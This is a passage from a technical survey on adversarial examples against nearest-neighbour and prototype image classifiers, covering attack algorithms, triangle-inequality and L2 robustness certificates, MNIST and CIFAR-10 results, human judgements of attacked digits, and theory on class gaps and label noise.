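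The first wall the algorithm reaches that leads into a cell with a wrong label gives the smallest change. A straight line from the input to the closest point with a wrong label may cross several walls, but none of them is further from the input than the line's endpoint. The algorithm therefore opens all the cells along the line before it considers any wall further out. If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last wall it removed is a lower bound on the smallest change, because it has already processed every closer wall.

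Listing the walls is difficult because a cell could have up to k(n − k) of them, and testing each one means solving another quadratic program. Sitawarin and colleagues proved that a new example can enter the neighbour set only if its ordinary Voronoi cell touches the cell of at least one current neighbour. Since computing even ordinary Voronoi cells is too slow in high dimensions, the practical version considers only a fixed number of examples close to each current neighbour. This version can miss walls, so it no longer guarantees the smallest change or provides a lower bound.

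The practical version found the smallest average changes on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of the seven for k = 7. Its average advantage over the best competitor was 11% at k = 3, 8% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 7. On the only image dataset, two clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST, its changes were 3% smaller at k = 3 but 2% larger at k = 7. It helped most where the classes overlap, because small wrong-class cells then lie close to the input and other attacks miss them. In some cases it took ten times as long as the next-best attack.

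### How far weak attacks overshoot

The 2020 paper by Sitawarin and Wagner compares three of these approaches on the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each and 200 test images. The sizes are average L2 changes:

| k | Attack | Average change | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, 50 cells | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.434 | 1 minute |
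| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Yang and colleagues, 50 cells | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.976 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the 2020 gradient attack finds changes 11% larger than the exact minimum, and the 2019 attack finds changes 39% larger. For k = 5, the newer gradient attack finds smaller changes than the search over 50 cells, which covers a shrinking fraction of the cells as k grows. Nobody computed the exact minimum for k = 5, so even the best result, 3.091, may be well above it. The exact method took 30 hours partly because of its software. Wang and colleagues needed three minutes for 100 digits with 30 times as many stored images, though on different hardware.

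A weak attack can also change the ranking of classifiers. On the full MNIST training set with k = 5, the 2019 attack needed an average change of 3.32 to make k-NN misclassify an image, while the 2020 attack needed only 2.19. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked an ordinary neural network, which required an average change of 1.40, and an adversarially trained one, which required 2.83. So k-NN looks more robust than the adversarially trained network under the 2019 attack but less robust under the 2020 attack.

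Overshooting also makes an attacked image look more like a blend. On a straight path towards a target image, the target's share of the result grows in proportion to the distance travelled. Wang and colleagues ran the mean attack on the same 100 digits for which they had computed exact minima, and its average change was 4.561, about three times the minimum. Its images therefore contain far more of the other class than necessary. Because visible mixing depends partly on the attack, an image that looks like a blend is weak evidence about the classifier unless the change is known to be close to the minimum.

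### A certificate from the triangle inequality

A short argument can prove that an input is safe, which no attack can do. Let a be the distance from the input z to the nearest prototype of the right class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class, with a < b. Suppose an attacker moves z a distance r to a point x.

The triangle inequality says that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. So x is at most a + r from the right-class prototype. It is also at least b − r from every wrong-class prototype, since otherwise the route from z through x would reach that prototype in less than b. The label cannot change while

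a + r < b − r, that is, while r < (b − a)/2.

This number, (b − a)/2, is the hypothesis margin. The classifier computes a and b anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Khan and colleagues credit Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann with making the connection to adversarial robustness explicit in 2020, for distances that come from a norm or something similar. Voráček and Hein showed that symmetry and the triangle inequality are enough, so the inputs need not be vectors. However, the certificate requires the attacker and the classifier to use the same distance.

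The same reasoning covers 1-NN, as *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) notes. For k-NN, it shows that the set of neighbours stays the same as long as the change to the input is smaller than half the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th distances. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version for learned distances, in which the safe radius shrinks by a factor that reflects how fast those distances can change as the input moves. This k-NN certificate can be very conservative. If the six nearest digits are all 4s, swapping the fifth and sixth doesn't change a 5-NN classifier's prediction, but the certified radius may still be close to zero.

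Some prototype networks combine evidence from all prototypes instead of picking the closest one, and the argument can be adapted to them. If similarity decays exponentially with distance, moving the input by r can multiply or divide the similarity by at most e^(r/σ), where σ sets the rate of decay. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) uses bounds of this kind to obtain a quadratic equation for each wrong class, and the smallest solution gives a proved lower bound on the minimum perturbation.

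### Tighter bounds for L2 prototypes

With L2 distances, the hypothesis margin can be far too low. Take one prototype from each class, a distance D apart. The exact distance to the wall between them is (b² − a²)/(2D), which we can rewrite as

(b − a)/2 × (a + b)/D.

So the true minimum is the hypothesis margin multiplied by (a + b)/D. This factor is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the two prototypes. In the three-pixel example with an unusual third pixel, z = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the distances to the prototypes are 0.64 and 1.35 and the margin is 0.35, but the minimum is 0.495. The third pixel adds to both distances without changing the distance to the decision boundary. Real digits have many such unusual pixels. For Voráček and Hein's model with 4,000 prototypes, the margin on MNIST averaged 0.39, while the exact minimum averaged 1.99.

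With many prototypes, they build a better bound from the same wall distances. To make a wrong-class prototype wⱼ the closest, an attacker has to cross the wall between wⱼ and every right-class prototype, so the change must be at least as long as the distance to the furthest of these walls. The attacker can choose any wrong-class prototype, so the bound for the whole classifier is

minimum over j of (maximum over i of the distance to the wall between wᵢ and wⱼ).

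Wang and colleagues had already used this bound for 1-NN. Voráček and Hein added the limits on pixel values and showed how to compute it fast enough for training. Their fastest version uses only the correct-class prototype closest to the input. It takes about as many operations as computing the hypothesis margin and gives a bound that is at least as tight.

The bound is exact if the point where the attacker reaches the chosen wall is also at least as close to wⱼ as to every other right-class prototype. When this check fails, a quadratic program finds the exact value. The bounds rule out most candidates before any program is run. On MNIST the model needed an average of 1.8 out of a possible 3,600 programs per digit and took about half a second.

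Wang and colleagues extended the bound to k-NN. To fool a 3-NN classifier with two classes, an attack needs two wrong-class examples among the three nearest, so it can leave one right-class example closer than both. For each wrong-class example, the change must therefore be at least as large as the distance to the second-furthest wall. Because the attack needs two wrong-class examples, the second-smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the smallest change that succeeds.

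This leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds for larger k. On the digits 0 and 8, the average minimum change was between 2.27 and 2.49 for 1-NN and between 2.18 and 3.79 for 9-NN, so these figures cannot show whether a larger k made the classifier more robust.

### When exact certification is feasible

Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the smallest change exactly for each combination of the classifier's distance and the attacker's norm. A polynomial-time method takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem has no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

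| Classifier's distance | Change measured in L1 | Change measured in L2 | Change measured in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| L2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| L-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The L2 row is easy because the boundaries between prototypes are flat. The other two distances give bent boundaries, and the region where one prototype is nearest need not be convex. With L-infinity distances, a single pair of prototypes is easy to handle. The problem becomes hard only when the attacker has to move the input closer to a wrong-class prototype than to many right-class prototypes at once. Lower bounds for these classifiers can therefore be computed from pairs, even though finding the exact minimum is intractable.

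### Certified results on MNIST

Voráček and Hein trained their prototypes to maximise the lower bound, averaged over the training images. They capped each image's contribution so that a few very safe images could not make up for many vulnerable ones. The GLVQ loss uses a relative distance instead, so lowering it does not directly raise robust accuracy.

The table gives exact robust accuracy, in per cent, for L2 changes of three sizes:

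| Classifier | No attack | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's model | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1-NN | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |

A loose certificate can greatly understate a model's robustness. At 1.58, the hypothesis margin certified a robust accuracy of only 34.4% for GLVQ, about half the true figure. The 1-NN classifier does much worse than either prototype model under attack, although its accuracy on clean images is about the same.

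The best neural network with a deterministic certificate in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at a perturbation size of 1.58. Its accuracy under attack was 81.9%, so its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the prototype model's 73.0%. Prototypes have an advantage partly because their robustness is easier to prove.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It did better at a radius of 1.5, with 81.8%, but the same smoothed model could certify nothing at a radius of 2. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still described Voráček and Hein's result as the best deterministic L2 certificate on MNIST.

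The L2 model also has exact guarantees in the other norms. It classified 85.8% of the test digits correctly under every change of at most 1 in L1, 0.3 in L2 or 0.1 in L-infinity. A neural network trained for robustness in all three norms had a certified accuracy of 79.2% and an accuracy of 87.6% under attack.

For larger L-infinity changes, neural networks do much better. At a limit of 0.3, Voráček and Hein certified 78.7% for their own L-infinity prototype model and 80.8% for the GLVQ version, while the best network reached 93.1%. Attacks lowered the accuracy of both prototype models to within 0.3 percentage points of their certified figures, so loose bounds do not explain the difference.

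## What attacked images look like and how much they have to change

According to the algebra, the smallest L2 change that fools a nearest-neighbour or prototype classifier mixes in stored images of another class. Most of the pictures and measurements we can use to judge whether people can see this mixture come from two MNIST studies, one from 2018 and one from 2019.

### A nearest-neighbour baseline and a model that redraws digits

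Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wanted a classifier whose adversarial examples would look ambiguous to people. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, they compared their own model with a 1-NN classifier, a plain neural network, and a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

Their model, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), tries to redraw the input as each of the ten digits. For each digit they trained a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One network compresses an image into eight numbers, and the other, the decoder, draws an image from eight numbers. To classify an input x, ABS searches for the eight numbers z that let each decoder match x best. It tries 8,000 random settings per class and then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Apart from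 a constant, the score of class c is the largest value, over all z, of

−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z),

where G_c(z) is the decoder's drawing, σ is a fixed number, and K(z) is a penalty that grows as z moves away from zero. The class with the highest score wins.

ABS therefore resembles a prototype classifier whose prototypes are all the images its decoders can draw. The prototypes of each class form a curved surface, rather than flat ones as in GTLVQ. Because the penalty K(z) does not depend on x, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is again the difference between the best drawing of the wrong digit and the best drawing of the right one. If the search finds the best drawings and no pixel reaches its limit, the smallest L2 change is a multiple of that difference. One would expect attacks on ABS to produce blends, for the same reason as in GTLVQ.

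Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Some attacks follow gradients, which the researchers had to estimate numerically for 1-NN and ABS. The Boundary Attack and their own Pointwise Attack use only the labels that the classifier returns. The Pointwise Attack adds random speckle until the label changes, then restores every pixel it can while keeping the wrong label. They also designed Latent Descent to attack ABS. It repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the model's best reconstruction of it as a wrong digit.

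The table gives the median size of the smallest change that any attack found. Binary ABS is a version of ABS that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | L2 | L-infinity | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
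| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

The 1-NN classifier withstood larger L2 changes than the plain network, but in L0 the two were almost equal. ABS did best in L2. With changes of up to 1.5, it still labelled 80% of digits correctly, compared with 53% for 1-NN, 35% for the adversarially trained network and 8% for the plain one. Binary ABS did best in L-infinity, where rounding pixel values helps because brightening a black pixel has no effect until it reaches 0.5.

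Schott and colleagues also displayed the smallest L2 changes. These were almost invisible for the plain network, while those for the adversarially trained network were easy to see but made little sense as parts of digits. With 1-NN, some of the images interpolated between two digits, "almost by design". Most of the ABS images had moved towards the perceptual boundary, where a person would hesitate between the original digit and the new one.

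The word "some" is consistent with the algebra, which guarantees a mixture of training images but not that the mixture will be visible. The ABS images call for more caution, because Latent Descent produces blends by construction. It probably does not account for all of them, since two general-purpose attacks needed slightly smaller changes on the typical digit, with medians of 2.4 and 2.6 against 2.7 for Latent Descent.

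### Prototype models against neural networks

Saralajew and colleagues adopted much of this design in 2019 to test LVQ models. They ran nine attacks, with the default settings of a standard software package, on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Five of the attacks use gradients and four use only the classifier's output. For comparison they attacked a plain network of their own and the same adversarially trained network as in 2018. The median smallest changes were:

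| Model | Prototypes per digit | Accuracy without attack | L2 | L-infinity | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 99% | 1.5 | 0.12 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99% | 1.5 | 0.38 | 4 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 1.5 | 0.11 | 22 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.19 | 32 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.17 | 34 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 2.2 | 0.19 | 35 |

In L2, the larger prototype models needed changes at least 40% bigger than either network did, even though they had not been trained on attacked images. Their lead was even larger in L0. A third LVQ model, which learns its own distance measure, was the weakest of all in L2, with medians of 0.6 or less. Extra prototypes greatly improved GLVQ's accuracy and L2 median but helped GTLVQ much less. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this is because the manifold of each digit is nearly flat, so one flat surface already describes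 it well.

Under L-infinity the adversarially trained network was far ahead, with a median of 0.38 against 0.19 for the best prototype models. When attackers could change every pixel by up to 0.3, it labelled 93% of digits correctly, compared with 5% for GLVQ with 128 prototypes and 4% for GTLVQ with ten. The network had trained on this kind of attack, which explains part of the gap. But the best networks were also ahead of prototype models designed for L-infinity, according to the lower and upper bounds computed in 2022.

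The prototype models were also less accurate on ordinary digits. GLVQ with 128 prototypes mislabelled about 5% of them and GTLVQ with ten about 3%, compared with 1% for the networks. The L2 medians already include these errors, because each mislabelled digit counts as a change of size zero.

Saralajew and colleagues saw the interpolations in the GLVQ and GTLVQ images most clearly with the Boundary Attack and two gradient attacks, DeepFool and the basic iterative method. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it, while the basic iterative method takes many small steps along the gradient. The Pointwise Attack had to add recognisable parts of other digits. Against GLVQ it added the horizontal bar of a 2, and against GTLVQ it closed the top of a 4 into the ring of a 9.

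The bar and the ring are especially good evidence because the Pointwise Attack starts from random speckle and has no information about what other digits look like. The pixels that remain are those the wrong label depends on, so if they form a bar or a ring, that shape comes from the classifier. The bar and the ring also match the algebra's prediction for L0, fragments of another digit at full strength.

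### How close the attacks came to the minimum

Attack strength matters because overshooting can exaggerate a blend, and the attacks of 2019 varied widely in strength. Against GLVQ with 128 prototypes, the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient, found no successful change for more than half the digits. The basic iterative method had a median change of 2.1 on the same model.

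The choice of attack could reverse the robustness ranking. Against the adversarially trained network, the two strongest gradient attacks had L2 medians of 4.9 and 5.5, while the Boundary Attack had a median of 1.5. With only gradient attacks, Saralajew and colleagues would have concluded that this network was more than twice as robust in L2 as the prototype models.

Later exact calculations suggest that the combined attacks came close to finding the smallest changes that fool nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers. With L2 changes of up to 1.5, the 2018 attacks left 1-NN with 53% accuracy, and Voráček and Hein computed an exact figure of 52.1%. The 2019 attacks left GLVQ with 68%, and the exact figure for a separately trained GLVQ model is 69.7%. No such check exists for the two networks. Their true medians may be lower than 1.5, which would make the prototype models' L2 advantage larger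 than it looks. The smallest change that fools ABS is also uncertain, because the lower bound that Schott and colleagues estimated averages 0.69, far below the median of 2.3 that their attacks achieved.

The published pictures from 2019 are less reliable than the combined measurements because each picture shows one attack's result, not the smallest change that any attack found. The Gaussian blur attack, for example, needed a median L2 change of 6.7 to fool GLVQ with 128 prototypes, about three times the combined figure.

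### How much the pictures can support

The 2019 observation rests on only ten attacked digits per model, one for each digit from 0 to 9, each made with a different attack or version of an attack. Saralajew and colleagues chose the digits at random from those that every model had labelled correctly, so they did not pick flattering examples. But with one image per model for each attack, a reader cannot tell whether the bar of a 2 is typical or due to chance. In 2018, Schott and colleagues showed more images, including random samples from each quarter of the range of change sizes.

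Neither group reported how many images were blends, and in both cases the people who described the images had also built or trained the models. Nobody appears to have asked independent viewers to rate attacked images from k-NN or LVQ classifiers, or to have measured how much of a second class such images contain. In 2026 Khan and colleagues cited the robustness of their own GLVQ models as support for the 2019 description, but this is weak support because fooling a classifier can take large changes that look like nothing in particular, as it did with the adversarially trained network of 2018.

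The amount of mixing would be easy to compute. When a single pair of prototypes determines the smallest change, the strength of the added copy, t, is the length of the change divided by the distance between the prototypes. If the prototypes are 7 apart, a change of length 2.1 would contain the wrong-class prototype at 30% of full strength. For a network, one could look for the difference between two training images that best matches the direction of the change. A close match would indicate a blend even if the change was too faint to see.

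*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a pilot study in which 11 people looked at attacked images without knowing the original labels and named the label they thought a reasonable classifier would choose for each. When the attacked model was an ordinary network trained on MNIST, they named the attacker's target for 2.0% of the images. For a network trained so that small changes to the input have little effect on its output, the figure was 16.4%. People also found more of that network's mistakes reasonable (41.8% against 26.0%), though with so few participants the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

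The low figure for ordinary networks agrees with a larger experiment in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), in which 349 online participants could still recognise the great majority of attacked digits. The higher figure shows that a classifier can have adversarial examples that resemble another class even if it doesn't store examples. Some adversarially trained networks also produce blends.

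### What people see in related models

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) come closest to a human test of a nearest-neighbour rule in *Controversial stimuli*. They adjusted random noise until two models confidently disagreed, with one detecting a 7, for instance, and the other a 3. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits.

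Of nine models, ABS predicted the ratings best. A kernel density model came second. It adds up a bell-shaped function of the pixel distance from the input to each training image of a class, which makes it nearly the same as the smooth substitute that Papernot and colleagues used to attack 1-NN. When Golan and colleagues generated images to make either model disagree with a conventionally trained network, the images almost always looked like the digit that ABS or the kernel density model had detected.

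So on MNIST, a rule based on pixel distances to stored examples responds to strokes that people recognise, which makes visible blends more plausible. This evidence is indirect, because an image built from noise to satisfy two models is different from the smallest change to a real digit. Also, on ordinary test digits, the conventional networks predicted people's ratings better than ABS or the kernel density model did.

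Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested ABS by looking for changes that alter what people see but not the model's label. For each of 100 test digits, they found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then copied into the test image only some of the clusters of pixels where the two differed. Forty people labelled samples of the results. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

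ABS often kept the old label. On images that people had relabelled, it agreed with them 58% of the time, while an undefended network agreed 80% of the time. With L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 14% and 33%. These results rule out the broad claim that ABS divides up the space of images as people do. They do not contradict Schott and colleagues, who were describing the smallest L2 changes, because an image can be near both the model's boundary and the human one even if the two boundaries are far apart elsewhere.

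They also cast doubt on the L0 figures for prototype models. The successful images of Tramèr and colleagues differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average, while the L0 medians for GLVQ and GTLVQ were 32 and 35 pixels. The comparison is rough because the digits and methods differ, but an attack that changes 35 pixels may well turn a 4 into something most people would call a 9. A classifier that still labelled it 4 would then get a higher robustness score even though 9 was the better answer.

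### Why photographs are harder

Pixel distance works unusually well on MNIST because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even so, a small shift can produce a large distance. Suppose an image contains only a vertical white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels completely, an L2 distance of 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5, so the original is closer to a blank image than to the shifted copy.

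In photographs, objects vary in position, size, pose and lighting, and the background often fills more of the frame than the object does. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance that matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. If a distance always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would label everything as people do.

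Accuracy is low on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Voráček and Hein report 48.6% for GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class, 35.7% for 1-NN, and 49.2% for their own prototype model with 800 prototypes per class. Two neural networks with robustness certificates reached about 77% in the same comparison. ABS reached 54% in a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, only slightly better than the prototype models.

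The agreement with human viewers also disappears. When Golan and colleagues repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10 with 60 people, the kernel density model, which had ranked second on MNIST, ranked last of seven models. People mostly could not tell what kind of object it had detected.

No comparable study seems to have examined how blends look when k-NN or LVQ classifiers work on the pixels of photographs or clothing images. The exact CIFAR-10 results suggest that many would be invisible. L2 changes of up to 0.25 reduce the accuracy of GLVQ from 48.6% to 37.9%, so about a fifth of the photographs it labels correctly are within 0.25 of a wrong label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 0.25 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The smallest change is still a mixture of prototypes, but a person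 would see only the original photograph.

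## When nearest-neighbour boundaries are robust and when they are not

A 1-NN classifier resists small changes to its input if gaps separate the classes and the training examples cover each class densely. If the classes overlap or some labels are wrong, adding more training data can make the classifier easier to fool. Most of the evidence for this comes from theorems whose assumptions real images only partly satisfy.

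### Classes with a gap between them

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the manifolds of different classes do not touch. They define the decision axis as the set of points whose closest points on the data manifold belong to two or more classes. If two classes lie on parallel lines in a plane, the decision axis is the line halfway between them. The reach, R, is the shortest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis.

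An attacker who can start anywhere on the manifold and move by up to ε can reach every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. A classifier withstands all such attacks if it labels the whole tube correctly. This is possible whenever ε is less than R, because the decision axis then lies outside the tube and could serve as the boundary.

A 1-NN classifier has to manage with a finite set of examples. Suppose that every point on the manifold has a training example within distance δ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that 1-NN then labels the whole tube correctly if

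δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

To see why, take any point q in the tube, and let p be the closest point to q on the manifold of the correct class. The distance from q to p is at most ε.

- Any point s of another class is at least 2R from p. The straight line from p to s has to cross the decision axis, and the crossing point is at least R from each of them.
- By the triangle inequality, s is therefore at least 2R − ε from q.
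- Some training example lies within δ of p. It must belong to the correct class, since δ is less than 2R, and it is at most ε + δ from q.

So the correct example is closer as long as ε + δ is less than 2R − ε, which rearranges to the condition above. If the two sides are equal, the worst case is a tie. If the training examples lie up to τ off the manifold, the limit on δ falls by τ.

The condition is demanding, because even with ε = 0 it implies that 1-NN never mislabels a clean input. On MNIST, 1-NN mislabels about 3% of the test digits, so the training set fails the condition, either because it leaves some kinds of digit uncovered or because some digits of different classes are too close together. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and many individual digits can be safe even when the whole set fails it.

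The proof works in any norm, but the best boundary for one norm can be poor for another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two concentric spheres, one for each class. If the radii are 1 and 3 and the space has 784 dimensions, the L2 decision axis stays at L2 distance 1 from the inner sphere, while their formula puts the L-infinity decision axis within L2 distance 0.1 of it. Schott and colleagues had blamed overfitting for the L2 weakness of a network trained against L-infinity changes. The spheres example suggests that the network may instead have learned the right boundary for L-infinity.

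A classifier that is accurate on clean data can still be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs, even when there is a gap between the classes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give the example of a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into boxes and labels each by a vote of the training examples inside it. Suppose one class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25, the other fills the interval from 0.5 to 1, and each accounts for half the inputs. The box between them contains no examples, so the classifier gives it a default label. If the default is the second class's label, the boundary sits at 0.25, at the edge of the first class. The classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but changes of up to 0.1 can fool it on a fifth of them. A 1-NN classifier puts the boundary near 0.375, in the middle of the gap.

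If the classes are more than 2r apart, the robust accuracy of k-NN against all changes smaller than r provably approaches 100% as the training set grows. This holds even for k = 1, and for larger k as long as k becomes a vanishing fraction of the training set. In a test on two interlocking crescents of points, with L-infinity changes of up to 0.1, the robust accuracy of 1-NN rose towards 100% as the training set grew, while that of the histogram classifier settled near 50%.

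### Why cells stretch away from the data

The covering condition depends on the dimension of the manifold, not on the number of pixels, because when the examples are dense, their Voronoi cells are long and thin and extend away from the manifold.

In a simple example, two classes lie on parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, with training examples every 0.1 along each plane. Each example's cell is about 0.1 wide along the plane, because neighbouring examples on the same plane limit it. Moving straight off the plane adds the same amount to the squared distance to every example on that plane, so it never changes which of them is closest. The cell therefore extends a distance of about 1 towards the other plane, where an example of the other class becomes closer, and without limit in the opposite direction. If the space has hundreds of further dimensions at right angles to both planes, the cell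 is unlimited in those too, since moving along them adds the same amount to every squared distance.

This example also allows an exact calculation of how many training examples are enough. The decision axis is halfway between the planes, so R is 1. Let q be a point at height ε above the first plane, on the side facing the second. The closest example on its own plane may be δ to one side, at a distance of √(ε² + δ²), while an example of the other class may be directly overhead, at a distance of 2 − ε. For 1-NN to be right, we need

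ε² + δ² ≤ (2 − ε)², which gives δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training, a learner that guarantees the right label only within distance R of each training example. For that learner, q has to lie inside one of the balls of radius 1, so

ε² + δ² ≤ 1, which gives δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

At ε = 0.5, the 1-NN classifier tolerates δ up to 1.41, while the other learner needs δ to be at most 0.87. The number of examples needed to cover an m-dimensional surface grows as (1/δ)^m, so the other learner needs about 1.63^m times as many. This is about 2.7 times as many for a two-dimensional surface and 135 times as many for a ten-dimensional one.

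The balls do badly because they fill so little of the tube. In one experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two square planes with sides of length 20 and 450 training examples, enough to put every point of the planes within distance 1 of an example. By their volume bound, in 500 dimensions, balls of radius 1 around these examples fill less than 1% of the tube of the same radius. A real network may also classify points outside the balls correctly. But when Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained a network on this data, they could still fool it with changes smaller than 1, and the changes needed shrank as they added dimensions. Training on 6,498 examples helped, but the network remained less robust than 1-NN with 450.

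The experiment suits 1-NN unusually well because both planes have the same grid of training examples, and real data would not line up this way. The matching grids put the 1-NN boundary exactly halfway between the planes, which is the best boundary possible.

### The number of dimensions that matters

The manifold's own dimension, often called the intrinsic dimension, still severely affects nearest-neighbour classifiers, because the number of examples needed to cover the manifold grows exponentially with it. A grid that puts every point of a 20-by-20 square within a distance of 1 from an example needs about 200 points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula for such grids gives 10¹⁵ points for a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length. Other arrangements need fewer points, but the number still grows exponentially.

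*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) credits Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues with showing that attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers become more effective as the intrinsic dimension rises. A simple calculation suggests why. If examples are spread evenly over an m-dimensional manifold, the distance from an input to its j-th closest example grows roughly as j^(1/m). If the 99 closest examples belong to the right class and the 100th to a wrong one, the wrong-class example is ten times as far away as the closest right-class one in two dimensions, but only 1.26 times as far in 20. In the 20-dimensional case, a change to the input that is small compared with either distance can therefore make the wrong-class example the closer of the two.

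### Tests on real digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested nearest neighbours on MNIST. They made L-infinity attacks on the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, then gave the attacked images to a nearest-neighbour classifier. The two classifiers did about equally well for changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in the network's training. At 0.5, an iterative attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours still labelled 78% of the images correctly. With a one-step attack of the same size, the network's accuracy was 39% and that of nearest neighbours was again 78%.

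These figures do not measure the robustness of nearest neighbours, because the attacker targeted a different classifier. A change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier could have a true robust accuracy near 78% at that size. When Schott and colleagues attacked 1-NN itself, the median L-infinity change was only 0.19.

An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool them. At each step it found the input's nearest neighbours, then moved the image away from those of the right class and towards the others. The network was robust to the resulting images, which suggests that the two classifiers have different weaknesses. In the four examples shown, the attacked digits had begun to look like other digits. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell thought most people would read one of them as an 8, although the network was 91% confident that it was a 0. They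 took this as evidence that nearest neighbours come closer than the network to the boundary people draw between digits. But four images are a small sample, and the attack moves images towards other digits by design, so some resemblance to those digits would appear whatever the boundary looked like.

### Overlapping classes and wrong labels

In practice, the classes often have no gap between them. Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, and people sometimes mislabel images. Statisticians describe this with η(x), the probability that an input x has label 1 rather than label 0. If η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, both labels can occur at x.

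Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that if both labels have nonzero probability at a point x, the smallest perturbation that changes a k-NN classifier's prediction there shrinks towards zero as the training set grows with k fixed. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density near x and that η, the probability of label 1 given the input, varies continuously there.

1-NN becomes less robust around x as examples accumulate there, because some of them have the rarer label and the closest of these gets closer to x. Each example with the rarer label has its own Voronoi cell, and an attacker only has to move x into one of these cells.

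A larger fixed k delays this but does not prevent it. In the proof, a small ball around x contains many separate spots, each with its own k neighbours. At any of these spots, the rarer label may have a majority by chance. If one example in ten has the rarer label, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one spot where it wins the vote needs about 29 spots for k = 1, 106 for k = 3 and 3,400 for k = 9. With enough training data, any ball, however small, contains that many spots.

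A 1-NN classifier can be fairly accurate without being robust. If one label in ten is wrong in every region of the input space, the accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82% as the training set grows, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier. In the same limit, an arbitrarily small change to almost any input can alter the prediction.

The smallest L2 change that alters the prediction is still a mixture of stored images, but it is too small to see where wrongly labelled examples crowd around the input. Visible blends are far more likely when the training set has no wrong labels and clear gaps between the classes.

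### How many neighbours are enough

If k grows with the training set, the votes become reliable. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible, if k is of the order of

√(d n log n),

where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of training examples. At this size, every ball that contains k examples has close to the expected proportion of each label. Accuracy needs only typical balls to be reliable. Robustness needs all of them to be, because the attacker chooses where to look.

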